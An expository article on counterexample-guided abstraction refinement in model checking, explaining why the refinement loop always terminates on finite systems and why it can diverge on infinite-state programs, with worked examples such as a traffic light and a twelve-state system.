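# Termination of counterexample-guided abstraction refinement

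## The refinement loop and what it means for it to end

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) is a method for automatically checking whether a system, such as a circuit or a computer program, can ever do something it should not. Most real systems have far too many possible states to check one by one, so the method checks a simplified model. If the model is safe, so is the system. If the model contains a violation, the method tests whether the real system contains it too. If it doesn't, the method uses the false alarm to find which missing detail matters, adds that detail to the model, and checks again.

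CEGAR starts again after every false alarm. It always finishes on a finite system, but on a program with unbounded numbers, or a system with continuous quantities such as temperature or position, it can keep producing false alarms forever. A good part of the theory concerns the extra conditions that rule this out.

CEGAR grew out of model checking, the automatic search of a system's states for violations of a stated property. *Model Checking and Abstraction* (Clarke, Grumberg and Long, 1994) showed how to build a simplified model of a program without constructing the full one. In the same year Robert Kurshan published localization reduction, an earlier loop that used false alarms to decide which parts of a system to restore. The conference paper *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) presented the general method under its present name, and the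 journal article *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2003) gave the full theory. CAV (2015), the field's main conference, gave its award jointly to Clarke, Grumberg, Hardin, Jha, Lu, Kurshan, Veith and Harel for localization reduction and CEGAR.

### Systems and their abstract models

The concrete system is the system to be verified. It consists of a set of states, a set of initial states, and a set of transitions that determines which states can follow which. A state is a complete snapshot of the system. For a program, it includes the value of every variable and the line about to execute. A run starts in an initial state and follows transitions. A safety property specifies a set of unsafe states, and the system satisfies the property if no run reaches one of them. *Predicate Abstraction for Program Verification*, by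 Jhala, Podelski and Rybalchenko, accordingly treats safety as the question of whether an error state is reachable.

The difficulty is the number of states, which each variable multiplies by the number of values it can take. Two variables with four values each and one with two values give 32 states. A hardware design with 500 latches, each holding one bit, can have up to 2^500.

An abstraction function, written h, assigns every concrete state to an abstract state. Many concrete states usually share one abstract state, so h divides the system into classes. To turn the classes into a model that one can check, there has to be a rule for initial states and transitions, and the rule in CEGAR is existential abstraction:

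- An abstract state is initial if at least one concrete state in its class is initial.
- There is a transition from abstract state a to abstract state b if there are concrete states s and t, with h(s) = a and h(t) = b, such that the system has a transition from s to t.

One concrete transition between two classes is therefore enough to create an abstract transition between them. Clarke and colleagues also require states in the same class to agree on every basic condition that the property mentions. For a safety property, each abstract state is then either wholly safe or wholly unsafe.

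These definitions imply that a safety proof for the abstract model also holds for the concrete system. Suppose the concrete system has a run s0, s1, ..., sn that ends in an unsafe state. Then h(s0), h(s1), ..., h(sn) is a run of the abstract model that also ends in an unsafe state. The state h(s0) is initial because s0 is, each concrete transition gives an abstract transition between the corresponding states, and h(sn) is unsafe because sn is. So if the abstract model has no violation, neither does the concrete system. The abstract model is an over-approximation, meaning it allows every behaviour of the concrete system and possibly more.

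False alarms come from the abstract model's extra runs. In an abstract run through the classes a, b and c, the first transition guarantees that some state in a leads to some state in b, and the second that some state in b leads to some state in c, but the two states in b may differ. If no single state in b can both be reached from a and lead to c, no concrete run follows the abstract one. A counterexample is a run of a model that violates the property, and a counterexample of the abstract model is spurious if it matches no run of the concrete system.

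Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with a US traffic light, which goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. Their abstraction keeps red and merges green and yellow into a single state, "go". The merged model has a transition from red to go (because red leads to green), one from go to red (because yellow leads to red), and one from go to itself (because green leads to yellow). The property is that the light always turns red again eventually. This is not a safety property, since only an infinite run can violate it, but spurious counterexamples arise in the same way. The real light has the property, but the merged model does not, because it contains the endless run red, go, go, go, and so on. The step from go to go stands for the change from green to yellow, which the real light can make only once before it must turn red. The merged model can repeat this step because it does not distinguish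 a light that has already made the change from one that has not.

The same article also has an example with a proper safety property: a car must never be driving while the light is red. The light may stay on its current colour for a while, and a car may be driving at the next moment only if the light is green now. Merging green and yellow again gives a model that proves this property. A transition into "red and driving" would have to start from a state where the light is green, so that the car may drive next, and also not green, so that the light can be red next. No concrete state is both, so the merged model has no such transition. A merge that ruins the check of one property can be harmless for another, so it makes sense to use failed checks to decide how much detail a model needs.

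How one computes the abstraction affects which states are reachable. If one merges the colours separately in the light and in the car's rule, then combines the results, "red and driving" becomes reachable, because the merged colour can turn red, as yellow can, and lets the car drive, as green does. Clarke and colleagues use this example to show the effect of abstracting components one at a time. This method takes much less computation than exact existential abstraction, which is often impractical to compute for a large design. Its result is still an over-approximation, so safety proofs still transfer, but it produces more false alarms.

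### The loop

With these pieces in place, the method has four steps.

1. Build an initial abstract model. Clarke and colleagues merge any two states that neither the conditions in the program text nor those in the property can tell apart.
2. Check the abstract model. If it has no counterexample, report that the system is safe and stop.
3. If it has a counterexample, test it on the concrete system. If a concrete run matches it, report that run as a real violation and stop.
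4. If no concrete run matches, refine the model, which means splitting abstract states so that the spurious counterexample disappears, and go back to step 2.

The test in step 3 checks all the concrete runs together rather than one at a time. It starts with all the initial states in the first class of the counterexample, computes every state in the second class that they can reach in one step, then every state in the third class that those can reach in one step, and so on. If the final set is non-empty, there is a real violation. If a set becomes empty along the way, the counterexample is spurious, and the last non-empty set shows where the model was too coarse.

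Clarke and colleagues work through a system with twelve states, numbered 1 to 12 and grouped in threes. The abstract counterexample passes through all four groups in order. The test starts with states 1, 2 and 3, continues to 4, 5 and 6, and then reaches only state 9 in the third group. State 9 has no transition into the fourth group, so the set of reached states becomes empty there. The abstract transition from the third group to the fourth exists because of state 7, which has a transition into the fourth group but cannot be reached by any run. State 8 is also unreachable and has no transition into the fourth group. The repair splits the third group to separate 7 from 9. State 8 can go with either, and their algorithm leaves it with 7. Runs from the second group then enter a group with no transition to the fourth, which eliminates the false alarm.

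A run that one refinement has removed cannot come back, because later refinements only split classes further and every run of a finer model corresponds to a run of the coarser model before it. This guarantee is known as progress. Jhala and colleagues note that for programs, too, the loop never analyses the same counterexample twice.

Progress in every round does not guarantee that the loop terminates, because ruling out one counterexample may leave others. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) describes a refinement that leaves no abstract path to an error at the length of the current counterexample, and adds that paths of different length may remain for later rounds. If there are infinitely many lengths to go through, the loop can keep refining without ever reaching a verdict.

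### Predicate abstraction

For software, the usual way to define the classes is predicate abstraction. A predicate is a true-or-false condition on the state, such as x < y. Predicate abstraction uses a finite set of predicates and merges states that agree on all of them, so an abstract state records only which predicates hold.

A small program from Clarke and colleagues has two variables, x and y, each with the possible values 0, 1 and 2. It starts with x = 0 and y = 1. (The original also has a reset signal, which makes no difference to the point.) While x is below y, each step raises x by one. When the two are equal, x returns to 0 and y goes up by one, or back to 0 if it was already 2. When x is above y, nothing changes. The conditions x = y, x < y and y = 2 sort the nine concrete states into five classes:

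| Class | x = y | x < y | y = 2 | Concrete states (x, y) | Can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | false | false | (0,0), (1,1) | B, C |
| B | false | true | false | (0,1) | A |
| C | false | true | true | (0,2), (1,2) | C, D |
| D | true | false | true | (2,2) | A |
| E | false | false | false | (1,0), (2,0), (2,1) | E |

Suppose the safety property is that x never exceeds y, so E is the unsafe class. The model starts in B and can reach A, C and D but never E, which proves the property for the program. The model also has runs that the program lacks. For example, it can alternate between B and A forever, whereas the program goes from (0,1) to (1,1) and then to (0,2), which lies in C. These extra runs don't invalidate the proof because none of them reaches E.

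The single predicate x > y would have been enough, because every step from a state with x ≤ y leads to another state with x ≤ y. Three predicates are still few, but in a program with hundreds of variables, choosing the predicates is most of the difficulty.

Predicate abstraction becomes indispensable when the set of states is infinite. If x and y ranged over all the integers, the same three predicates would give six classes rather than five, because x > y and y = 2 could be true together. In general, n predicates give at most 2^n classes, however many concrete states there are. *Construction of Abstract State Graphs with PVS* (Graf and Saidi, 1997) introduced the technique for this purpose. Its method uses a theorem prover to determine, for each step of the program, which predicates must be true afterwards and which must be false. Where the prover can establish neither, the model allows both,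 so a failed proof makes the model coarser but not wrong.

One test case was the alternating bit protocol, a scheme for passing messages reliably over an unreliable channel. An existing method that computed the necessary invariant directly, working backwards from the property, did not terminate. With predicates taken from the protocol's conditions, the prover received 34 implications and produced an abstract model with five states in 68 seconds. That model was not quite precise enough to show that the receiver is never more than one message behind, but adding one predicate made it so.

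Graf and Saidi left the choice of predicates to the user, whereas CEGAR derives them from spurious counterexamples. Jhala and colleagues give a short program with three variables that assumes y ≥ z, increments x while x < y, and then asserts x ≥ z. In the first round, the predicates track only which line the program is on, so the abstract model contains a path that passes the assumption, skips the loop and fails the assertion. No concrete run can follow this path, because the assumption gives y ≥ z and skipping the loop requires x ≥ y, which together imply x ≥ z. The refinement step extracts the predicates y ≥ z and x ≥ z from this contradiction. With these added, the second round finds no path to the error, and the refinement loop ends with a proof. The example is easy because the predicates that rule out this one path happen to rule out every other path to the error, including those that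 go round the program's loop any number of times.

### Three senses of ending

"The loop ends" can mean that it stops at all, that it stops with a correct verdict, or that it does so within the time and memory available. These come apart in practice, and results about one are easy to misread as results about another. (Using CEGAR to prove that a program terminates, in the sense that each of its own runs is finite, is a different subject with its own abstraction techniques.)

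With finitely many predicates, the abstract model is finite, so checking it always terminates, even if the program has infinitely many states. If the test of each counterexample also terminates, the loop can run forever only by refining the abstraction endlessly, which is known as divergence. Divergence is possible only when the system has infinitely many states, because the classes of a finite system can be split only finitely many times.

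Termination alone is easy to guarantee, since a tool could give up after ten rounds and print "unknown". Clarke and colleagues mention other abstraction techniques, based on three-valued logic, that may terminate without a definite answer. The CEGAR loop ends only with a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". It reports "safe" when the abstract model has no counterexample, which is correct because the model is an over-approximation. It reports "unsafe" only when a counterexample has passed the test on the concrete system, so the violation is real. Poor refinements can therefore add rounds, possibly infinitely many, but they cannot produce a wrong verdict. This assumes that the model covers every behaviour of the system and that there is a concrete system on which to run the test.

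The loop can also stop because it runs out of time or memory. *Temporal HAL-API Dependencies as a Gateway to Formal Embedded Software Development* (2025), which applies the method to C programs, lists the possible outcomes of a check as a proof, a real counterexample, or a timeout, after which the program may be correct or incorrect. It is also unclear after a timeout whether the loop was diverging or was one round short of a proof.

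The number of rounds depends heavily on the starting model and on how much each refinement removes. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the refinement with the fewest new classes is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. They instead use a fast heuristic that may create more classes than necessary. Having many rounds is still a concern in hardware design. *NeuroAbs* (2026) observes that a coarse abstraction often leads to many counterexamples and iterations. It reduces each counterexample to the signals that matter for the violation, so that the refinement is better targeted.

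On finite systems, the third sense usually matters most. Clarke and colleagues tried their method on a Fujitsu multimedia processor design with about 350 variables, corresponding to some 500 latches. Two conventional model checkers had failed on it, although the design is finite and an exhaustive search of it must end in principle. CEGAR abstracted 144 of the variables and found a subtle error after three refinements.

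## Why the loop always ends on a finite system

The loop ends on a finite system because it can split classes only finitely many times. Every false alarm reveals at least two concrete states that wrongly share a class, and the refinement separates them. Each refinement therefore increases the number of classes, which cannot exceed the number of concrete states.

### Dead-end states and bad states

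Suppose a counterexample passes through the classes c1, c2, ..., cm, and let S1, S2, ..., Sm be the sets of concrete states that the test reaches in these classes. Clarke and colleagues prove that a concrete run matches the counterexample exactly when none of these sets is empty. If there is such a run, its states lie in S1, S2 and so on, so none of the sets is empty. Conversely, if the last set has a member, one can build a matching run by starting from that state, picking a state in the previous set that leads to it, and continuing back to an initial state.

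For a spurious counterexample, then, one of the sets is empty. It cannot be S1, because existential abstraction makes c1 initial only if c1 contains an initial state. So there is a last non-empty set, Sf, and its class cf comes before the end of the path. Clarke and colleagues call cf the failure state and sort the concrete states in it into three kinds:

- Dead-end states are the members of Sf. A run can get to them by following the counterexample, but they have no transition into the next class.
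- Bad states do have a transition into the next class, but no run that follows the counterexample arrives at them.
- Irrelevant states are all the others.

The failure state cf contains at least one dead-end state, since Sf is not empty. It also contains at least one bad state, because the abstract model has a transition from cf to the next class only if some concrete state in cf has a transition into that class. No state can be both, so cf contains at least two concrete states and can be split.

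### Counting the rounds

A refinement that separates every dead-end state from every bad state must split the failure state into at least two classes. If the system has n concrete states and the loop starts with k classes, there can be at most n − k refinements. If the loop reaches that limit, every class contains a single state, so the abstract model is a copy of the concrete system and all its counterexamples are real. Each round also takes a finite amount of work, since it consists of checking a finite model and computing finitely many finite sets.

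In the twelve-state example, the bound is eight refinements, because there are twelve states in four classes. The failure state is the third class, in which 9 is the dead-end state, 7 the bad state and 8 the irrelevant one. After the split, the model has five classes, with these transitions along the path of the counterexample:

| Class | States the test reaches | Leads to |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | 1, 2, 3 | {4, 5, 6} |
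| {4, 5, 6} | 4, 5, 6 | {9} |
| {9} | 9 | nothing |
| {7, 8} | none | {10, 11, 12} |
| {10, 11, 12} | none | (end of the counterexample) |

If the last class is the unsafe one and no other route leads to it, the next check finds the model safe, so the loop ends after one refinement out of a possible eight.

A smaller system shows that the loop can need every round the bound allows. Its states are p, q, r, s and t, where only p is initial and only t is unsafe. Its transitions go from p to r, from q to s and from s to t, so no run reaches t. Let the initial classes be {p, q}, {r, s} and {t}. The abstract model has a path through all three. The test goes from p to r and stops there, so r is a dead-end state and s is a bad state. After the first refinement separates them, there is still an abstract path from {p, q} to {s} to {t}, because q leads to s. The failure state is now {p, q}, with p as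 the dead-end state and q as the bad state. The second refinement separates these, and the false alarm is gone because {q} is not initial. The loop has made two refinements, which equals the bound n − k = 5 − 3 = 2.

So one split may leave a finer version of the same false alarm, and it can take several splits to make progress in the strict sense of removing a counterexample for good. The counting argument still holds, because it relies only on a class being split each time.

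### Counterexamples that loop

Clarke and colleagues derive their main theorem from this argument. Given a finite system and a suitable property, their algorithm always finds an abstract model that has the property exactly when the concrete system does. A property is suitable if it makes a claim about all runs and each of its counterexamples is either a finite path or a finite path followed by a cycle that repeats forever.

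Safety properties always qualify, since a finite path to an unsafe state refutes them. The property "either every run eventually visits A, or every run eventually visits B" does not qualify. Refuting it takes one run that avoids A forever and another that avoids B forever, and a single path or loop cannot in general represent both. The restriction exists because the algorithms for testing and refining handle only paths and loops. The limit on the number of splits holds for any property.

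Loops need a separate test because a concrete run would have to follow the abstract cycle forever, and nobody can simulate an infinite run. Simulating the cycle until the sets of reached states start to repeat may take very long, because an abstract cycle can contain several concrete cycles of different lengths. The sets repeat only after the least common multiple of those lengths, which is 210 turns for cycles of 2, 3, 5 and 7 turns.

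Clarke and colleagues show that far fewer unrollings are enough. Let m be the number of concrete states in the smallest class on the cycle. The test unrolls the cycle m + 1 times and checks the result as an ordinary finite path. If no concrete run matches this path, the counterexample is spurious, because an infinite concrete run around the cycle would also match the path. If a concrete run matches, it visits the smallest class m + 1 times, and since that class has only m states, the run visits one of them at least twice. The part of the run between two visits to the same state is a concrete cycle that the system can repeat forever, so the counterexample is real.

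In the merged traffic light, the class "go" contains two states, so the test replaces the endless run with the path red, go, go, go. Starting from red, the test reaches green, then yellow, and then stops because yellow does not lead to another state in "go". Yellow is therefore the dead-end state and green the bad one. (The papers describe bad states as unreachable, which is too strong here, because the real light does turn green, though not at this point in the path.) The refinement separates green from yellow and restores the original light after one round, the maximum possible here. Two turns would have been too few, since red, green, yellow is a real run. The conference paper by Clarke and colleagues gives the number of turns as m, and the journal version gives it as m + 1.

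The test depends on at least one class on the cycle being finite. Suppose a program starts with x at any positive whole number and lowers it by one until it reaches zero. An abstraction that records only whether x is positive has a loop in which x stays positive forever. No concrete run does this, but for any number of turns, some run starts high enough to complete them, so no finite amount of unwinding would show that the loop is spurious.

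### What the proof relies on

The test of the counterexample has to be exact. If it overestimated the sets of reached states, it could report a violation that occurs in no run, and if it underestimated them, it could dismiss a real one. An exact test takes a lot of computation because it has to handle all the detail that the abstract model leaves out. Barner, Geist and Gringauze report in *Symbolic Localization Reduction with Reconstruction Layering and Backtracking* that this step often became unmanageable on industrial circuits at IBM. They restore the missing variables in layers, starting with those that directly influence the variables already in the model, and test the counterexample again after each layer. A counterexample that is impossible with only some of the variables restored is also impossible in the full system, so the test can often stop early without losing exactness.

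Clarke and colleagues compute some of the abstract model's transitions component by component, which adds abstract transitions that no concrete transition supports. This is how "red and driving" becomes reachable in one version of the light and the car. They state that the method still always succeeds, because the test runs on the concrete system and treats these transitions like any others. However, the separation argument does not cover every such case. One abstract path starts with the light red and the car stopped, spends two steps in "go and stopped", and ends in "red and driving". By the second of those steps, the test has reached both green and yellow with the car stopped, which is the whole class. Neither state leads to "red and driving", so both are dead-end states and there is no bad state to separate them from. A tool then has to delete the unsupported transition rather than split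 a class. If it does, the loop still ends, because there are only finitely many transitions to delete between one split and the next.

Refinement also has to separate dead-end states from bad ones, but it need not separate all of them at once. Computing every dead-end and bad state is impractical for large circuits, so Clarke, Gupta and colleagues use samples of each kind in *SAT based Abstraction-Refinement using ILP and Machine Learning Techniques*. Their abstraction keeps some variables visible and hides the rest, and each refinement makes enough hidden variables visible to tell the sampled dead-end states from the sampled bad ones. States that the sample missed may remain together, in which case the counterexample survives the round. But all the states in a class agree on the visible variables, so telling any two of them apart requires at least one hidden variable. Each round therefore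 makes at least one of the finitely many hidden variables visible, so the loop must end.

Finally, splits have to be permanent. If a tool merged classes back together to save memory, it could bring back an old false alarm, split the same class as before, merge the parts again, and repeat this forever, even on a system with two states.

The proof uses the number of concrete states only to limit the number of splits. The same reasoning can therefore work for paths in an infinite system if the system's states fall into finitely many distinguishable kinds and refinement never splits a kind.

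### Localization reduction

Kurshan's localization reduction has a smaller bound on the number of refinements. It starts with the parts of the system that influence the property most directly and replaces all other variables with free inputs, which can take any value at any time. When a counterexample is spurious, the method restores some of the freed variables. Each of these is restored completely, so there can be no more refinements than there were free variables at the start.

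For a design with 500 latches, this gives at most 500 rounds, whereas n − k can be close to 2^500. The two bounds are compatible because one round of localization can split many classes. Restoring a single latch divides every class according to whether the latch holds 0 or 1, which can double the size of the model, so ten rounds can multiply it by 1,024. The method of Clarke and colleagues can instead distinguish a few values of a variable and leave the others merged, so the model grows more slowly.

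It is not obvious which is better in practice. Barner and colleagues tried the more general method on their circuits and in most cases ran out of capacity. They went back to keeping or freeing whole variables, arguing that the finer abstractions need more rounds and bring little benefit. But fewer rounds do not always mean less work. In the experiments by Clarke, Gupta and colleagues, one way of choosing samples took ten rounds and 85 seconds on a circuit called IU50, while another took seven rounds but 15,120 seconds and ended with a somewhat larger model.

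### Why the best refinement is hard to find

Any refinement that separates the dead-end states from the bad ones is enough for termination, but it is better to add as few classes as possible. If a tool could divide the failure state arbitrarily, two classes would always be enough, one for the dead-end states and one for everything else. Clarke and colleagues do not allow arbitrary divisions, because representing them would take too many resources. They treat the variables in separate groups, and a refinement has to divide the values of each group independently.

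Clarke and colleagues give an example with two variables. In the failure state, v1 can be 3, 4 or 5 and v2 can be 7, 8 or 9, which makes nine concrete states:

| | v1 = 3 | v1 = 4 | v1 = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v2 = 7 | bad | irrelevant | irrelevant |
| v2 = 8 | dead-end | irrelevant | bad |
| v2 = 9 | irrelevant | dead-end | dead-end |

Refinement requires choosing which columns and which rows to keep merged. Two columns can stay merged if no row has a dead-end state in one and a bad state in the other, and the same goes for rows. Merging columns 4 and 5 and rows 7 and 9 leaves four classes, the fewest possible. Merging columns 3 and 4 instead leaves six, because no two rows can then stay merged.

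The irrelevant states cause the difficulty because they are compatible with everything. Column 4 can merge with column 3 or column 5, but columns 3 and 5 clash in the middle row. A tool therefore has to choose between the two merges, and in a large table each choice affects many others.

Clarke and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard by showing that a fast method for it would also solve a well-known hard problem about graphs. That problem asks whether the points of a graph can be divided into at most K groups so that a line joins every pair of points within each group. Given a graph, they construct a table with one row and one column for each point. The diagonal entries are bad states. Off the diagonal, an entry is irrelevant if a line joins the two points and a dead-end state if not. Extra columns prevent any rows from merging. Two of the original columns can merge exactly when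 a line joins their points, so merging the columns into as few as possible amounts to finding the smallest number of groups. They add that probably no fast algorithm can find even a good approximation.

Without irrelevant states, two columns can merge only if they are identical, so the best refinement is unique and a fast algorithm finds it. Clarke and colleagues use this algorithm in all cases by counting irrelevant states as bad. In the example above, columns 4 and 5 still merge, but all three rows now differ, so the result has six classes instead of four.

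### The bound and the Fujitsu design

The bound is almost uninformative for the Fujitsu processor, which has roughly 500 latches. No computer could carry out anywhere near 2^500 (about 3 × 10^150) refinements. The actual number was three, on a 200 MHz machine with one gigabyte of memory.

The initial model is probably part of the reason. It already distinguished all the conditions that the program text tests, except those on variables far from the property, so the refinements had little to add. The property also concerned only the transfer of data between the chip's buses, so much of the design was irrelevant to it.

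People had also done a lot of abstraction beforehand. The full design had about 61,500 lines of hardware description code. Leaving out the processing and display units and other parts that didn't affect the bus transfers reduced it to about 4,000 registers. Fujitsu's engineers then removed the circuitry that carries the data, which left about 500 registers. The three refinements started from this reduced design.

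## Why the loop can run forever on an infinite system

Unlike a finite system, a program whose variables range over all the integers puts no limit on the number of splits, so the loop may refine forever. Sometimes the tool's predicates cannot express any proof that the program is safe, so no choice of refinements would help. In other cases a short proof exists, but the loop keeps choosing refinements that don't lead to it.

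### No loop can settle every program

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program, started on a given input, eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1937 that no algorithm can do this correctly in every case. If such an algorithm existed, one could use it to write a program D that takes the text of any program and checks whether that program stops when given its own text. D then runs forever if the program would stop, and stops if it would not. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is a contradiction.

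Checking safety is at least as hard as the halting problem, because every halting question can be turned into a safety question. Given a program P and its input, we can add an unsafe line at every point where P would stop. The new program reaches an unsafe state exactly when P stops, so a CEGAR tool that gave a correct verdict on every program would solve the halting problem.

A tool that never gives a wrong verdict must therefore give no verdict on some programs. In *Relative Completeness of Abstraction Refinement for Software Model Checking*, Ball, Podelski and Rajamani (2002) look for a more modest standard for comparing refinement procedures, since none can terminate on every correct program.

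The argument holds even for very simple programs, because the halting problem is already unsolvable for machines with two counters, each holding a whole number that the machine can increment, decrement or compare with zero. The argument also applies to systems that look nothing like programs. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Generalized Graph Transformation Systems (Full Version)* (König, Rensink and colleagues, 2025) applies CEGAR to systems whose states are graphs and whose transitions add or delete nodes and edges. Such systems can simulate any Turing machine, so checking their safety is undecidable too.

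The theorem shows that no single tool can be right about every program. It does not show that there is a safe program that every tool gets wrong, since a tool can be built to print "safe" whenever it receives that particular program.

### Real violations come to light eventually

The loop can be set up so that it runs forever only on safe programs. To do this, the tool has to take the counterexamples from shortest to longest and be able to test each one. König and colleagues prove this for their graph systems, and the same reasoning applies to programs.

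Suppose the shortest real violation takes m steps. A program has finitely many statements, so there are finitely many sequences of at most m statements. Each refinement permanently rules out at least one sequence, as Jhala and Majumdar (2009) note in their survey. The loop can therefore raise only finitely many false alarms before it reaches the real violation. For a program with three statements whose shortest violation takes ten steps, there are at most 88,572 such sequences.

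The tool can check whether the program can follow a path even when there are infinitely many starting values, because it translates the whole path into one formula. This formula has a solution exactly when some values of the variables let the program follow the path. If the program only adds, subtracts and compares whole numbers, an algorithm can always determine whether there is a solution.

However, the order of the counterexamples matters. For example, a program might pick one of two branches at random, where one branch is safe but produces endless false alarms and the other contains an error 50 steps in. A tool that always examines counterexamples from the safe branch first never reaches the error, even though each refinement makes progress.

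The other requirement, that the tool can test every path, may also fail. The conditions that König and colleagues use to describe graphs are as expressive as first-order logic, in which no algorithm can always determine whether one statement follows from another. When their prover returns no answer for a path, the tool must try another counterexample or report a possible error, and the guarantee no longer holds.

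There is no matching guarantee for safe programs. A violation is a single finite run, so a systematic search eventually finds it, whereas safety is a claim about all runs. If some method eventually confirmed every safe program, one could alternate between that method and the search for violations. One of the two would always finish, so together they would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Ball and colleagues therefore consider termination only for correct programs.

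### When the predicates cannot express a proof

To prove a program safe, the loop has to find predicates that can be combined into an inductive invariant, which is a condition that holds initially and that every transition preserves. If the invariant also excludes the unsafe states, no run can reach them. Every safe program has such an invariant, namely the set of its reachable states. But the tool needs a formula for such an invariant in the language of its predicates, and there may be no such formula.

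The halting problem implies that some safe programs have no suitable invariant in the language the loop uses, provided an algorithm can check whether any given formula is such an invariant. If every safe program had one, listing all the formulas in the language and checking them one after another would eventually confirm every safe program, which is impossible. When a safe program has no suitable invariant in the language, the loop cannot prove it safe, whichever refinements it makes, and must diverge.

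Refinement can run forever even on a simple program. *A Practical and Complete Approach to Predicate Refinement* (Jhala and McMillan, 2006) gives an example with two short loops. The first sets each element x[i] of an array of n elements to zero, and the second checks that each element is zero. The program is safe, but the proof needs the condition that every element before position i is zero. Expressing "every" requires a quantifier, and most tools of this kind use predicates without quantifiers. Such predicates can mention particular elements, such as x[0] or x[i], but no finite number of them covers an array of unknown length.

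So whether divergence is avoidable depends on the language. The array program has a suitable invariant if the language includes quantifiers. A richer language can settle more programs, but the same argument shows that any language whose formulas an algorithm can check still misses some. *Refining Existential Properties in Separation Logic Analyses* (2015), which applies a similar loop to programs with linked data structures, notes that restricting the language enough to guarantee termination also reduces the set of programs that a tool can prove correct.

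### When the refinements miss a proof

Divergence is avoidable if the language does contain a suitable invariant and the loop never finds the predicates for it. Jhala and McMillan illustrate this with another short program:

```
x = i; y = j;
while (x != 0) { x--; y--; }
if (i == j) assert (y == 0);
```

The program copies i into x and j into y, then lowers both copies by one until x is zero. If i and j were equal, y should now be zero as well. This is always true, because x and y start out equal and go down together. (If i is negative, x never reaches zero, so the program never gets to the assertion.)

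Suppose the tool refines its model by working backwards from the failed assertion. At each line, it calculates what would have to be true there for the rest of the path to go through, and it adds the conditions that appear in this calculation as predicates. The first counterexample skips the loop in the program. For the assertion to fail, y must not be zero. For the program to have left its loop, x must be zero. Before the copying, this means that j is not zero and i is. But i and j are supposed to be equal, so the path is impossible. The next counterexample goes round the program's loop once, and the lowering of x and y shifts every number in the calculation by one:

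| Passes through the program's loop | What the false alarm would need at the start | New predicates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | i = j, i = 0, j ≠ 0 | i = j, x = 0, y = 0, i = 0, j = 0 |
| 1 | i = j, i = 1, j ≠ 1 | x = 1, y = 1, i = 1, j = 1 |
| 2 | i = j, i = 2, j ≠ 2 | x = 2, y = 2, i = 2, j = 2 |
| k | i = j, i = k, j ≠ k | x = k, y = k, i = k, j = k |

The predicates from the first round do not rule out the second counterexample, because they only compare the variables with zero and i with j. If i and j are both 7, the program enters its loop with x and y both 7. The model merges this state with one in which x is 1 and y is 5, because in both states i equals j and no variable is zero. From the second state, one pass makes x zero and leaves y at 4, so the assertion fails. The second round separates these two states but still merges the state where x and y are both 7 with one where x is 2 and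 y is 5, so the model now has a spurious counterexample with two passes through the loop.

After n rounds, the model keeps the values of x and y from 0 to n − 1 separate and merges all the others. It has no false alarms with fewer than n passes, but it still has one for every number of passes from n up. Each round permanently removes one path and leaves infinitely many, so the loop may never terminate even though it makes progress on every counterexample. If the variables were unsigned 32-bit numbers, the termination proof for finite systems would apply, but the loop could take about 4.3 billion rounds, one for each possible starting value of x.

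A single invariant, "if i = j, then x = y", proves the program safe, so all this work is unnecessary. The invariant holds after the copying, since x = i and y = j. Each pass preserves it, since x and y both go down by one while i and j stay the same. When the program leaves its loop, x is zero, so if i = j then y is zero too. The predicates i = j, x = 0 and x = y are enough for the proof, provided the tool treats lowering x and y as one step. The first round already supplies i = j and x = 0, but the backward calculation never produces x = y.

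Interpolants, another common source of predicates, can cause the same problem as working backwards. An interpolant is a formula taken from the proof that a path is impossible, and it describes what must hold midway along that path. For the path with one pass, Jhala and McMillan give an interpolant that leads to the predicates x = i, y = j, x = i − 1 and y = j − 1. These do relate the variables to one another, but the next path can just as well lead to x = i − 2 and y = j − 2, and the constants keep growing as before.

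These methods all produce an explanation of why one particular path is impossible. The explanation only has to be true along that path, whereas an inductive invariant must still hold after another pass from any state that satisfies it. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* illustrates the difference with a program that computes Fibonacci numbers. It starts with a = 0 and b = 1, and each pass replaces a with b and b with a + b. The condition a ≥ 0 is true throughout every run, but it is not inductive, because a state with a = 0 and b = −1 satisfies it and the next state does not. Adding b ≥ 0 makes it inductive. A refinement method can thus find a condition that is true and relevant but lacks the part needed to prove that it holds after any number of passes.

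Jhala and McMillan also tested several tools on 13 small C programs, chosen to need non-trivial invariants, all with loops and all provable without quantifiers. Blast, which took its predicates from interpolants, proved eight and diverged on the other five. Even programs of a few lines can therefore cause divergence, though a sample chosen this way does not show how common it is in ordinary code. For a related method that builds invariants from interpolants, *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* reports that the conditions that guarantee success typically do not hold for infinite systems, but that the method tends to perform well on them anyway.

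A refinement loop can diverge even on a program with a single state. *Predicate Abstraction with Under-approximation Refinement* describes such a loop, which uses under-approximations containing only behaviour that the program really has. On this program, it adds the predicates y ≥ 0, y + x ≥ 0, y + 2x ≥ 0 and so on forever, although a direct search of the program's states would finish at once. Each new predicate comes from tracing the previous one backwards through the assignment y = y + x. The termination proof for finite systems does not cover this loop, because the loop's refinements need not separate states that the program can reach and can keep dividing up combinations of x and y that never occur.

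### Telling a slow run from an endless one

Growing constants, like those in the x, y, i, j example, suggest that the loop will never end, but they don't prove it. Suppose the program first checks that i is between 0 and 1,000,000 and stops if it is not. The tool can add the same kind of predicates in the same order, but it runs out of values after about a million rounds and reports that the program is safe. Jhala and McMillan leave both possibilities open for the five programs on which Blast failed, writing that the constants went to infinity "or toward some intractably large upper bound".

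No test can determine, for every program, whether the loop will run forever on it. If the loop takes the shortest counterexample first and can test every path, it runs forever only on safe programs. A test that identified the programs on which the loop runs forever would therefore show that they are safe, and running the loop on any other program would eventually produce a verdict. Together, the test and the loop would decide the safety of every program, which is impossible.

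A proof can exist even when the loop runs forever. *Partial Predicate Abstraction and Counter-Example Guided Refinement* (Yavuz, 2017) gives the example of two processes that take numbered tickets, like customers in a shop, so that only one at a time uses a shared resource. The ticket numbers can rise forever, and an exact check that the two never use the resource together does not terminate. But a check that deliberately overestimates the set of dangerous states terminates and proves the property.

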